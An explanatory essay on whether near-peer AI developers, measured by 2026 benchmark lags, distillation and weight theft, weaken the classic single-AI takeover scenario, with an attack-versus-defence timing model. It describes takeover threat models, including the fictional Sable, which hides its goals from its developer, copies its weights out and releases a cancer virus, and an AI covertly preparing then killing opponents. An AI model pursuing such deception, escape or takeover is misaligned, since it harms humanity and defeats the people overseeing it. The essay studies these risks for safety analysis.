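# Near-peer AI models and the single-system takeover scenario

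## What did the single-system takeover scenarios assume?

A single-system takeover is a scenario in which one misaligned AI system, far ahead of all others, gains lasting control over humanity's future. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the familiar version of this idea between roughly 2005 and 2014, first in Yudkowsky's blog posts and then in a book by Bostrom. Both wrote before large language models, when nobody knew how many serious AI projects there would be or how closely they would follow one another.

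Several companies now have near-peer models, meaning models from different developers whose general capability differs by weeks or a few months of progress. Each model also runs as thousands of copies, which are separate sessions that share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) but see different inputs. Neither fact fits well with the older single-system takeover scenarios. But the danger they described has gone away only if it depended on the assumptions that no longer hold.

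### The story, step by step

The scenarios start from an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, which Yudkowsky restates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and the process could run far past human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky defended his own version in late 2008 against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky's argument rests on a loop in which an AI's work improves the AI itself. If an AI writes a better algorithm for storing memories than the one it uses, it can install the new one in itself and start its next job slightly better equipped. A programmer who writes a chess program doesn't get this benefit, because the finished program does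 nothing to improve his brain.

Yudkowsky used a bond to illustrate how growth changes when a process builds on its own output. If you spend the interest every year, your total returns grow in a straight line, y = m·t. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, growth depends on how much you have already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky did not think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI, but he drew a qualitative conclusion from them. A process that builds on its own output should either run out of easy improvements and stop, as happened with EURISKO, an early program that modified its own rules of thumb, or accelerate beyond human control. He thought a pace that people could comfortably follow was the least likely result, because it would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

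Yudkowsky called the runaway case FOOM. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes his definition of it as a fast, local increase in capability, where "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and the result is "way the hell smarter than anything else around". Most writers now speak of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years. "Local" is the most important word in Yudkowsky's definition here, because he expected the increase to happen inside one system, not across an industry.

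The strategic half of the scenario comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The first project to build such a system may start with only a modest lead, measured by the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. But the leader's progress now comes from the system's own work, while everyone else still moves at the speed of human research, so the gap in ability widens every day. According to Bostrom, reaching strong superintelligence a few months before anyone else might be enough to deal with every potential challenger. The system first prepares covertly and then acts in the open. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the takeover chapter, describes how the system carries out what it has prepared in this last phase, and may begin by killing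 people so that nobody is left to oppose it.

Bostrom calls the position the system has reached a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. It is not obvious that anyone in history has had one. In the online discussion of this chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, one reader proposed Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires with a few hundred men. Others answered that disease and local rebels accounted for much of their success. The same reader also proposed the American atomic monopoly of 1945, but somebody objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, so a few more ruined cities might not have defeated it.

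According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that an AI might try what the United States did not, because many of the things that hold human powers back do not apply to artificial systems. People hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a government has to keep its own officials in line. An AI with the wrong goals might have neither problem. It could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the top. An outcome shaped by one dominant actor is called unipolar, and one shaped by several actors, none of whom can dominate the rest, is called multipolar.

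### Five assumptions

The original scenarios included all of these assumptions, so writers rarely separated them. But each assumption can be false even if the others are true, and each supports a different part of the scenario.

The scenarios' most obvious assumption was that one developer would be far ahead. They needed it to get from a system that starts improving itself to a system with no equal. If three projects reached self-improvement within days of each other, Yudkowsky could be right about how it works in all three and there would still be no single winner. He expected a gap because he expected each project's improvements to stay within that project. The AI projects of 2008 mostly wrote their own code on incompatible designs, and what one program had learned was nearly useless to another. An AI that rewrote itself would therefore keep the gains to itself.

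The scenarios also assumed secrecy between the threshold and the takeover. The developer had to hide its work from rivals and governments, and the system had to hide its intentions from the developer. Hanson questioned whether the developer could do its part. If a FOOM took two years and the AI became visible after one, he said, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of. The scenario depends less on secrecy if the takeover is fast, because a process that takes a week doesn't have to stay hidden for long.

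The story also treats the system as one agent. A takeover involves many jobs at once, such as getting money, breaking into computers and building things, but the AI never bargains with itself over who does what or worries that some part of it will warn the humans. Human conspiracies are bad at coordinating like this, but Yudkowsky thought an AI would be good at it because it could watch all its investments simultaneously and read its advisers' source code.

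The scenarios also assume that no other AI can resist, and the final move depends on this. Human defenders are far outclassed by this point, so only another capable system could detect or block the plan. In the classic story, no such system exists because the leading AI is so far ahead. But resistance also depends on access and willingness. A rival that is nearly as capable might have no access to the places where it would need to intervene, or no inclination to do so, while a weaker system that already guards the right data centres might do better.

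Finally, the scenarios assume that people get only one attempt at controlling superintelligence. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with rocketry, where a failed landing can be retried after a few years' delay and some hundreds of millions of dollars. A failure to control superintelligence could, on the book's argument, kill everyone. This assumption makes the scenario hopeless and not merely frightening, because it rules out a clumsy early grab for power that fails, alarms people and teaches them something. It also depends heavily on a fast takeoff. If capability rises gradually, people should be able to learn from weaker systems, provided the lessons still apply to the strong ones.

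### Sable

The best-known recent version of the story is in the 2025 book Adler was reviewing, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. A fictional company, Galvanic, trains a model named Sable and runs it overnight on famous mathematics problems, using an enormous number of chips. During that run, Sable's copies work out that more resources and fewer restrictions would serve their ends, and they hide this from the company. Later Sable gets its weights onto hardware outside Galvanic's control, raises money and recruits people online. It releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors, short of workers and desperate for treatments, hand more and more computing power and physical labour over to AI. By the end, Sable has made itself superintelligent, has its own machinery and no longer needs humans.

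The Sable scenario differs from the older one in some details. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the older scenario as a small team whose system needs very little computing power and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months. Sable comes from a large company with a vast cluster, and it runs as many copies from the start. The scenario still makes all five assumptions. The copies act as one conspirator, no comparable AI gets in the way, and humanity does not get a second try. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI* says the story uses a single AI partly because one system will probably cross some important threshold first, and partly because it was easier to write.

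Critics have challenged the assumption of a fast takeoff. Collier's 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, points out that fast takeoff plays a major role in the Sable chapters, yet the book argues for it in only two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Collier does not believe him, and she has the stronger case on the claim that there is only a single attempt. Without a sharp break between today's systems and the dangerous ones, it is hard to see why nothing learned from today's systems would carry over. Other routes to disaster may not need that break.

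### Early dissent

Hanson had rejected the idea of a runaway leader from the beginning. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart built these tools so that his team would get better at building more, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

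He also listed factors that widen or narrow the winner's lead in a technological race. The lead grows when earlier wins help with later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they need one another's products. The first humans displaced their relatives almost entirely, but farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by neighbours copying them, and no early industrial region took over the world. He attributed this pattern mainly to leaks. He expected AI to look more like industry, with many projects trading with and imitating one another.

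Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI's capability would have to grow. Hanson estimated that for one AI to go from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week, its capability would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought this estimate was far too high. He pictured people working for some years to bring the AI to a critical point, after which its capability would grow by two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and then keep growing. Neither could measure any of this. By 2011 Hanson granted that the scenario had a small chance of happening and that somebody should be working on it.

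Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over the gradualist side. In a 2018 essay, he defined slow takeoff economically, as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports him describing the future as like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. In the 2014 discussion that KatjaGrace ran, Christiano had already argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output. He thought a firm that grew so rich without an army was more likely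 to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's.

Bostrom argued that whether a single project would win depended on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasted days or weeks, two projects would be unlikely to go through it at the same time. If it lasted years, several probably would, and anything in between could go either way. He also devoted a chapter to the risks of multipolar outcomes. Cheap digital workers could push wages below what a human needs to live on, and a singleton might still emerge later from the competition.

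The people who described a single-system takeover did not think that having several systems would make anyone safe. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky granted Hanson, for the sake of argument, an economy of different AIs selling improvements to one another. He concluded that humans would still be in trouble, because the AIs could easily coordinate to cut people out of their legal systems. Hanson disagreed. He expected AIs to keep enforcing at least limited property rights to keep the peace among themselves, which would leave even unproductive humans with a tiny share of an enormous income. In 2025, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, Yudkowsky and Soares still held that it does not really matter whether one AI or a collection of them carries out the takeover. Most safety researchers have moved somewhat away from the single-system scenario (AI 2027, a widely read forecast from 2025,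 has several competing AIs), but many remain worried.

The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler also has to withstand later attacks. An AI system that could never become a singleton might therefore still take part in a catastrophe. Assessing each of the five assumptions means finding out both whether it has failed and whether the danger ever depended on it.

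## How far ahead is the leading developer, and how do others catch up?

The old scenarios required one developer to be far ahead of everyone else. Of the five assumptions, this is the easiest to check, because anyone can buy access to most of the strongest models and test them. On broad measures, the leading developer in 2026 is weeks ahead of its nearest rival, and models that anyone can download follow some months later. But a few individual tests have shown much larger gaps.

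### One number for general capability

Tests of AI wear out quickly. Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can no longer rank them, and a test hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given those of 2023 almost nothing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, deals with this by fitting many tests, or benchmarks, onto a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's expected score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve. In its simplest form,

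score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the models' overlapping results, so a good score on a benchmark that defeats most models counts for more than a good score on an easy one.

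The index's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. When the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model has led for nearly as long since. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. This counts models, so the number also rises when a company overtakes its own best model. A company can stay close for a long time without leading.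 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026 with 161 points to the 160 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and ProPakistani reported that this was Anthropic's first time on top since 2024.

In September 2026 the highest score was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the second highest was 165. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 2-point lead is about seven weeks of progress. If the old METR comparison still holds, the leader can manage tasks about a third longer than the runner-up can (2^(2/5) ≈ 1.32).

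Even those seven weeks may be partly noise. In May 2026, the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, then the top model, ran from about 156 to 167, nearly six times a 2-point lead. Some of this uncertainty shifts all models' scores together, so their order is more reliable than their individual scores. Still, in September the company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on its own combined index.

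Four companies were this close in the May data. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models between 155 and 160, a spread that converts to less than four months. Competing releases also follow each other quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* came out eight days later.

### Models that anyone can download

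The leading companies mostly keep their models' weights private and sell access instead. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months.

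The four-month figure depends heavily on how the analysis defines "significantly". The analysis refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model's own score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. The four-month figure therefore rests on a lenient standard, by which the runner-up of September 2026 would probably count as level with GPT-6 Astra. The true gap may also be larger than the index suggests, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

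These lags also may not show how long a follower would need to catch up with the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on Artificial Analysis's index. But the best closed model had by then reached 60, against 51 for GLM-5.2. The 3.4 months measures how long ago a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level, and the time needed to reach 60 could be quite different, especially if the leader has just made an unusually large jump.

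Hacking is one of the abilities a takeover would use, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured how far open-weight models lag in it. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

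The institute also tested the models on simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack alone. One test was a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that might take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them, and the networks have no defenders who might notice an attack.

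The same institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. It is less clear that the gap kept closing, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in hacking in April 2026. Matching older models did not show that open-weight developers could repeat those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months,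 with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The lag was also about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

### What an average can hide

A combined index measures a model's general ability, but a takeover would depend on particular abilities. If two models are equal in nine of ten skills and one is 20 points better in the tenth, hacking, their simple averages differ by 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. In hacking alone, the weaker model is 17 months behind at that rate. The ECI gives more weight to informative benchmarks than a simple average would, but Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can still score low despite being very capable in its field.

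Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by only one point, or less than four weeks. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored 88%, while the standard version of GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra then reached 97.6%, against 87.8% for Fable 5.1, according to OpenAI's own results as relayed by Vellum. This level has only 43 problems, so the gap of ten percentage points is about four problems. Astra's score is also so close to the maximum that the test could not show a much larger lead in mathematics.

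The largest gap was on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a model learns to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% when it came out in July 2026, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as easily the best model on the test at the time. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A developer can therefore double the highest known score on an important test in less time than the median model spends on top of the index.

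Part of Astra's score came from outside the model. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to its task and manages what it remembers. Changing the harness made a bigger difference than switching from Opus 5 to Astra. A rival may be able to copy a good harness much faster than it could train a better model.

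Astra also made progress on Epoch AI's set of unsolved problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. MindStudio calls the gain small but real. A small gain on such problems could matter more than a big one on an ordinary exam, but there is no sensible way to convert it into a lead measured in weeks.

The leader in mathematics was not the leader in programming. Vellum reports scores of 68.1 for Fable 5, 67.2 for Fable 5.1 and 67.0 for Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, which is practically a tie. In Anthropic's own tests, relayed by The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, the newer Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, ahead of Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models, so these margins warrant some caution.

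A score also leaves out price. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. For the same money, a user could run Astra on more than twice as many tasks.

### How followers catch up

Yudkowsky expected a leading AI project to keep its gains to itself, while Hanson expected them to leak. Hanson has been closer to the truth for language models, and developers have several ways of learning from the leader.

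The cheapest way to catch up is to read what others publish. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. By September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, it no longer explained how it had trained them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a working method of its own four months later. By selling the models, OpenAI had already shown other developers that such models were possible and what they could do well. A developer that reaches a rival's capability soon after the rival has shown it, usually at lower cost, is called a fast follower.

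Staff who change employers bring knowledge that never appears in papers, including which expensive ideas failed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from its competitors. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's data, just below models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two months earlier. Meta also had plenty of money and chips, so it is hard to say how much of this recovery was due to the new staff.

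Repeating a result also takes less computing power than getting it first. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, around one eleventh as many. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5 but may have used over eighty times as many operations. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and developers also use computing power on many experiments before they train the finished model. But a follower can skip some of those experiments because another developer has already done them.

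A developer that is behind may also get help from the leader's own model. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers regularly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the three had gone through resellers and used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

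The accounts were apparently producing, in bulk, the good training examples a developer needs to copy a model. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. Others had Claude grade work against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such grades to reward a model for better answers during training. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and focused on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during this campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which would mean that one of Anthropic's followers was learning from its latest model that soon after release.

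The evidence comes from Anthropic, which traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data. The company also supports American export controls on advanced chips, and argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copying and so does not prove that the controls have failed. It did not say how much the copying had improved anyone's model. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described the accusation as part of a longer dispute over what separates fraud from normal industry practice. Anthropic may not be a neutral judge of that dispute, since authors have sued it for training on their books without permission.

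Distillation removes one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a lasting lead, because the copier works from ordinary text and the two models don't need compatible designs. But a developer that only copies can't get in front, because it needs a better model to learn from. It also learns only from the answers that model gives. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at attacking software, which would make sense if the American models refused to demonstrate such attacks and so left little to copy. Leading developers have also started to defend against distillation. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 has filters for distillation attempts, among other things, and passes the requests they catch to an older model. Copying can transfer a model's flaws along with its skills, so the follower may be less independent than its separate name suggests.

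Stealing the weights would be much quicker. The thief would get the entire model at once and could remove its safeguards and keep training it. The AI 2027 forecast includes such a theft by Chinese agents. In a real but milder case in 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model were circulating on file-sharing networks about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers. Because Meta had already sent the weights to many people, the leak is weak evidence of how hard it would be to break into a company's servers. A successful theft could cut a lag of months to days for someone who already has enough chips.

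### Who has enough computing power

Although imitation is common, only a few developers reach the frontier. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models were on average seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. China has able researchers who can read the same papers, but it has much less access to the most advanced chips, which the United States restricts. This probably explains much of the gap.

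Cheaper training does not cancel out an advantage in chips, because the leader can use the cheaper method too. If a new technique cuts the cost of training tenfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can rebuild the leader's last model, but the leader can use the same technique and all its chips to train the next one. The follower also knows roughly how good a model it will get for its money, whereas the leader has to pay for a very large training run before anyone knows how well the model will work. Very few companies can afford a run that large if the model turns out to be disappointing.

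Distillation also requires chips. The copier has to train a model on everything it collects. Some of the Claude exchanges were apparently meant for trial-and-error training, which requires the copier's own model to attempt tens of thousands of tasks. Anthropic therefore argues that chip controls limit copying as well as independent development. It has an interest in making this argument, but the technical point is sound.

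A developer with a stolen frontier model would still need computing power to use it at scale. The Geek describes a demonstration in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than a thousand AI agents for eight days while they wrote and checked a prototype operating system. A developer with the same weights but a small fraction of the chips could run only a few such agents at a time, so the same work would take far longer.

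## How large a lead would a takeover need?

How much a seven-week lead matters depends on how long the leading system needs to disable its rivals. The lead hardly matters if that takes two years, but if it takes three days, a rival seven weeks behind is too far back to stop it. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, turns this idea into a simple calculation.

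### A race between attack and defence

They imagine two AI systems that seek power and plan strategically. The leader tries to disable the follower permanently, and the follower tries to protect itself before that happens. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model describes the contest with four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It can end before the system is superintelligent, so this is not quite the usual meaning of takeoff.
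- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader prevails if

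TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

AT < LT + DT

If both systems take a year longer to develop, the attack and the defence both come a year later, so their order doesn't change. The follower has to defend itself faster than the leader can attack, by enough to make up its lag.

Nobody knows what these times would be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as uncertain. They give each time an average and a standard deviation, assume a normal distribution, and calculate the probability that the leader prevails. Any unit of time works if it is used throughout, but days are a natural choice.

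| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Probability that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | close to 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

In the second case, lag and defence together take 18 days on average, and the attack takes 30. The follower therefore has 12 days to spare on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 (√(3² + 3² + 1²)), so the leader is very unlikely to succeed. But the result is this extreme only because the standard deviations are so small, and nobody could predict to within a few days how long one AI system would need to disable another. If the standard deviation of the attack time is 15 days instead of 3, with the same averages, the leader's chance rises to about 0.22.

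The lags measured in 2026 range from weeks between the leading developers to four months or more for open-weight models. The next table applies the inequality to followers one month (30 days) and four months (120 days) behind. The attack and defence times are invented for illustration.

| Attack time | Defence time | Follower one month behind | Follower four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 10 days | leader prevails (7 < 40) | leader prevails (7 < 130) |
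| 60 days | 10 days | follower survives (60 > 40) | leader prevails (60 < 130) |
| 60 days | 45 days | leader prevails (60 < 75) | leader prevails (60 < 165) |
| 180 days | 45 days | follower survives (180 > 75) | follower survives (180 > 165) |

A lag of only one month changes the outcome in just one row, where the attack is fairly slow and the defence is quick. Neither follower survives an attack that takes a week, and even a follower with no lag would lose, because its defence takes ten days. A small lag therefore protects the follower only if the attack takes longer than the lag and the defence combined.

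Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example uncomfortably close to the present lags. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, might assign a 92% probability to either the lag or the defence time being longer than the attack time. The leader wins in all of those cases and may win in some others, so on this estimate its probability of winning is at least 92%.

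The inequality also implies that a lag of the same number of weeks puts near-peer developers at a greater disadvantage as AI systems get faster at everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a case with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51. The follower needs 101 units of time to catch up and defend itself, so the leader wins by one. If the systems have fewer resources and both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the follower needs only 126, so it survives. If better AI instead halves both times, the attack takes 50 and the follower needs 76, so the leader wins by 26.

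### What the inequality leaves out

Takeoff time cancels out in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, whereas Bostrom thought the speed of takeoff would largely decide whether one project won, and that its shape mattered too. Suppose takeoff lasts a year and the follower starts six months after the leader. If a system needs nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent, the leader finishes three months before the follower reaches that point. The leader's advantage in capability makes no difference in the model, because an attack always succeeds against an unfinished defence and always fails against a finished one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that takeoff matters again if a more capable attacker has a better chance of success. A system that is already superintelligent when it attacks would presumably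 also need less time to carry out the attack.

The two takeoff times may also differ, in which case the difference lengthens or shortens the lag. A follower that takes extra care over safety might need 30 days longer than the leader, which would turn a one-month lag into two months. One that can copy the leader's methods might need less time and make up part of its lag.

The inequality does not account for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not think it fits a conflict between AI and humanity, which they expect to be more like a conventional war than a hacking contest. A system that had disabled every rival AI would still have to deal with armies and with the people who run its data centres and power supply. A takeover should therefore take longer than the attack in the model, giving everyone else more time to react.

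People can also start on the defence early. If a developer's engineers find and repair the weak points in its systems before the follower's takeoff begins, the defence time shrinks to little or nothing. In the first row of the table above, a defence finished beforehand would stop the one-week attack regardless of the lag.

Having more than two systems also helps the defenders. The leader has to beat each rival's lag and defence time separately and divide its resources among the attacks. It must also judge that an attack is worth the risk. Suppose, again for illustration, that it values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 10 and a failed attack at 0. It should then attack if its chance of success is above 10%. If leaving them alone is worth 60 instead, the chance must be above 60%. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, and this may be common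 because developers don't always release their best models.

### Does more investment help the attacker or the defender?

Software defences don't reliably hold once built, because developers keep adding code and new code has new flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding such flaws. They found that the offence-defence balance, meaning the relative ease of carrying out attacks and protecting against them, can shift towards one side and then the other as both invest more.

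Their simplest version has a system with N flaws. The attacker's effort finds A of them at random, and the defender's effort finds D. The attacker can use only zero-days, which are flaws the defender doesn't know about. The expected number is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Raising both sides' investment equally therefore helps the attacker at first, when the defender has many flaws left to find, and later helps the defender, who has few left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves parts of the border open and a large one can cover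 all of it.

AI tools that find flaws cheaply have much the same effect as more investment by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought their short-term effect was unclear, but expected them to favour defence decisively in the long run if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. Defenders would also benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

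Finding most of the flaws may not be enough to prevent a takeover, though. A defender who has found nine out of ten still leaves the attacker with nearly one in ten, and a single flaw in the right place could let the attacker in. The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but somebody still has to write and install a fix.

### Attack and repair in 2026

In 2026, repairing software flaws took longer than finding and verifying them. In April, Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that participants had found more than 129,000 verified flaws by July, and that a Microsoft tool tested on the Linux kernel needed about 22 minutes and $3.60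 to verify each suspected flaw.

Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly release, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair what Mythos had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, apparently in part because organisations rushed out repairs that broke other things. Rushed repairs can therefore cause some of the damage that an attacker would have caused.

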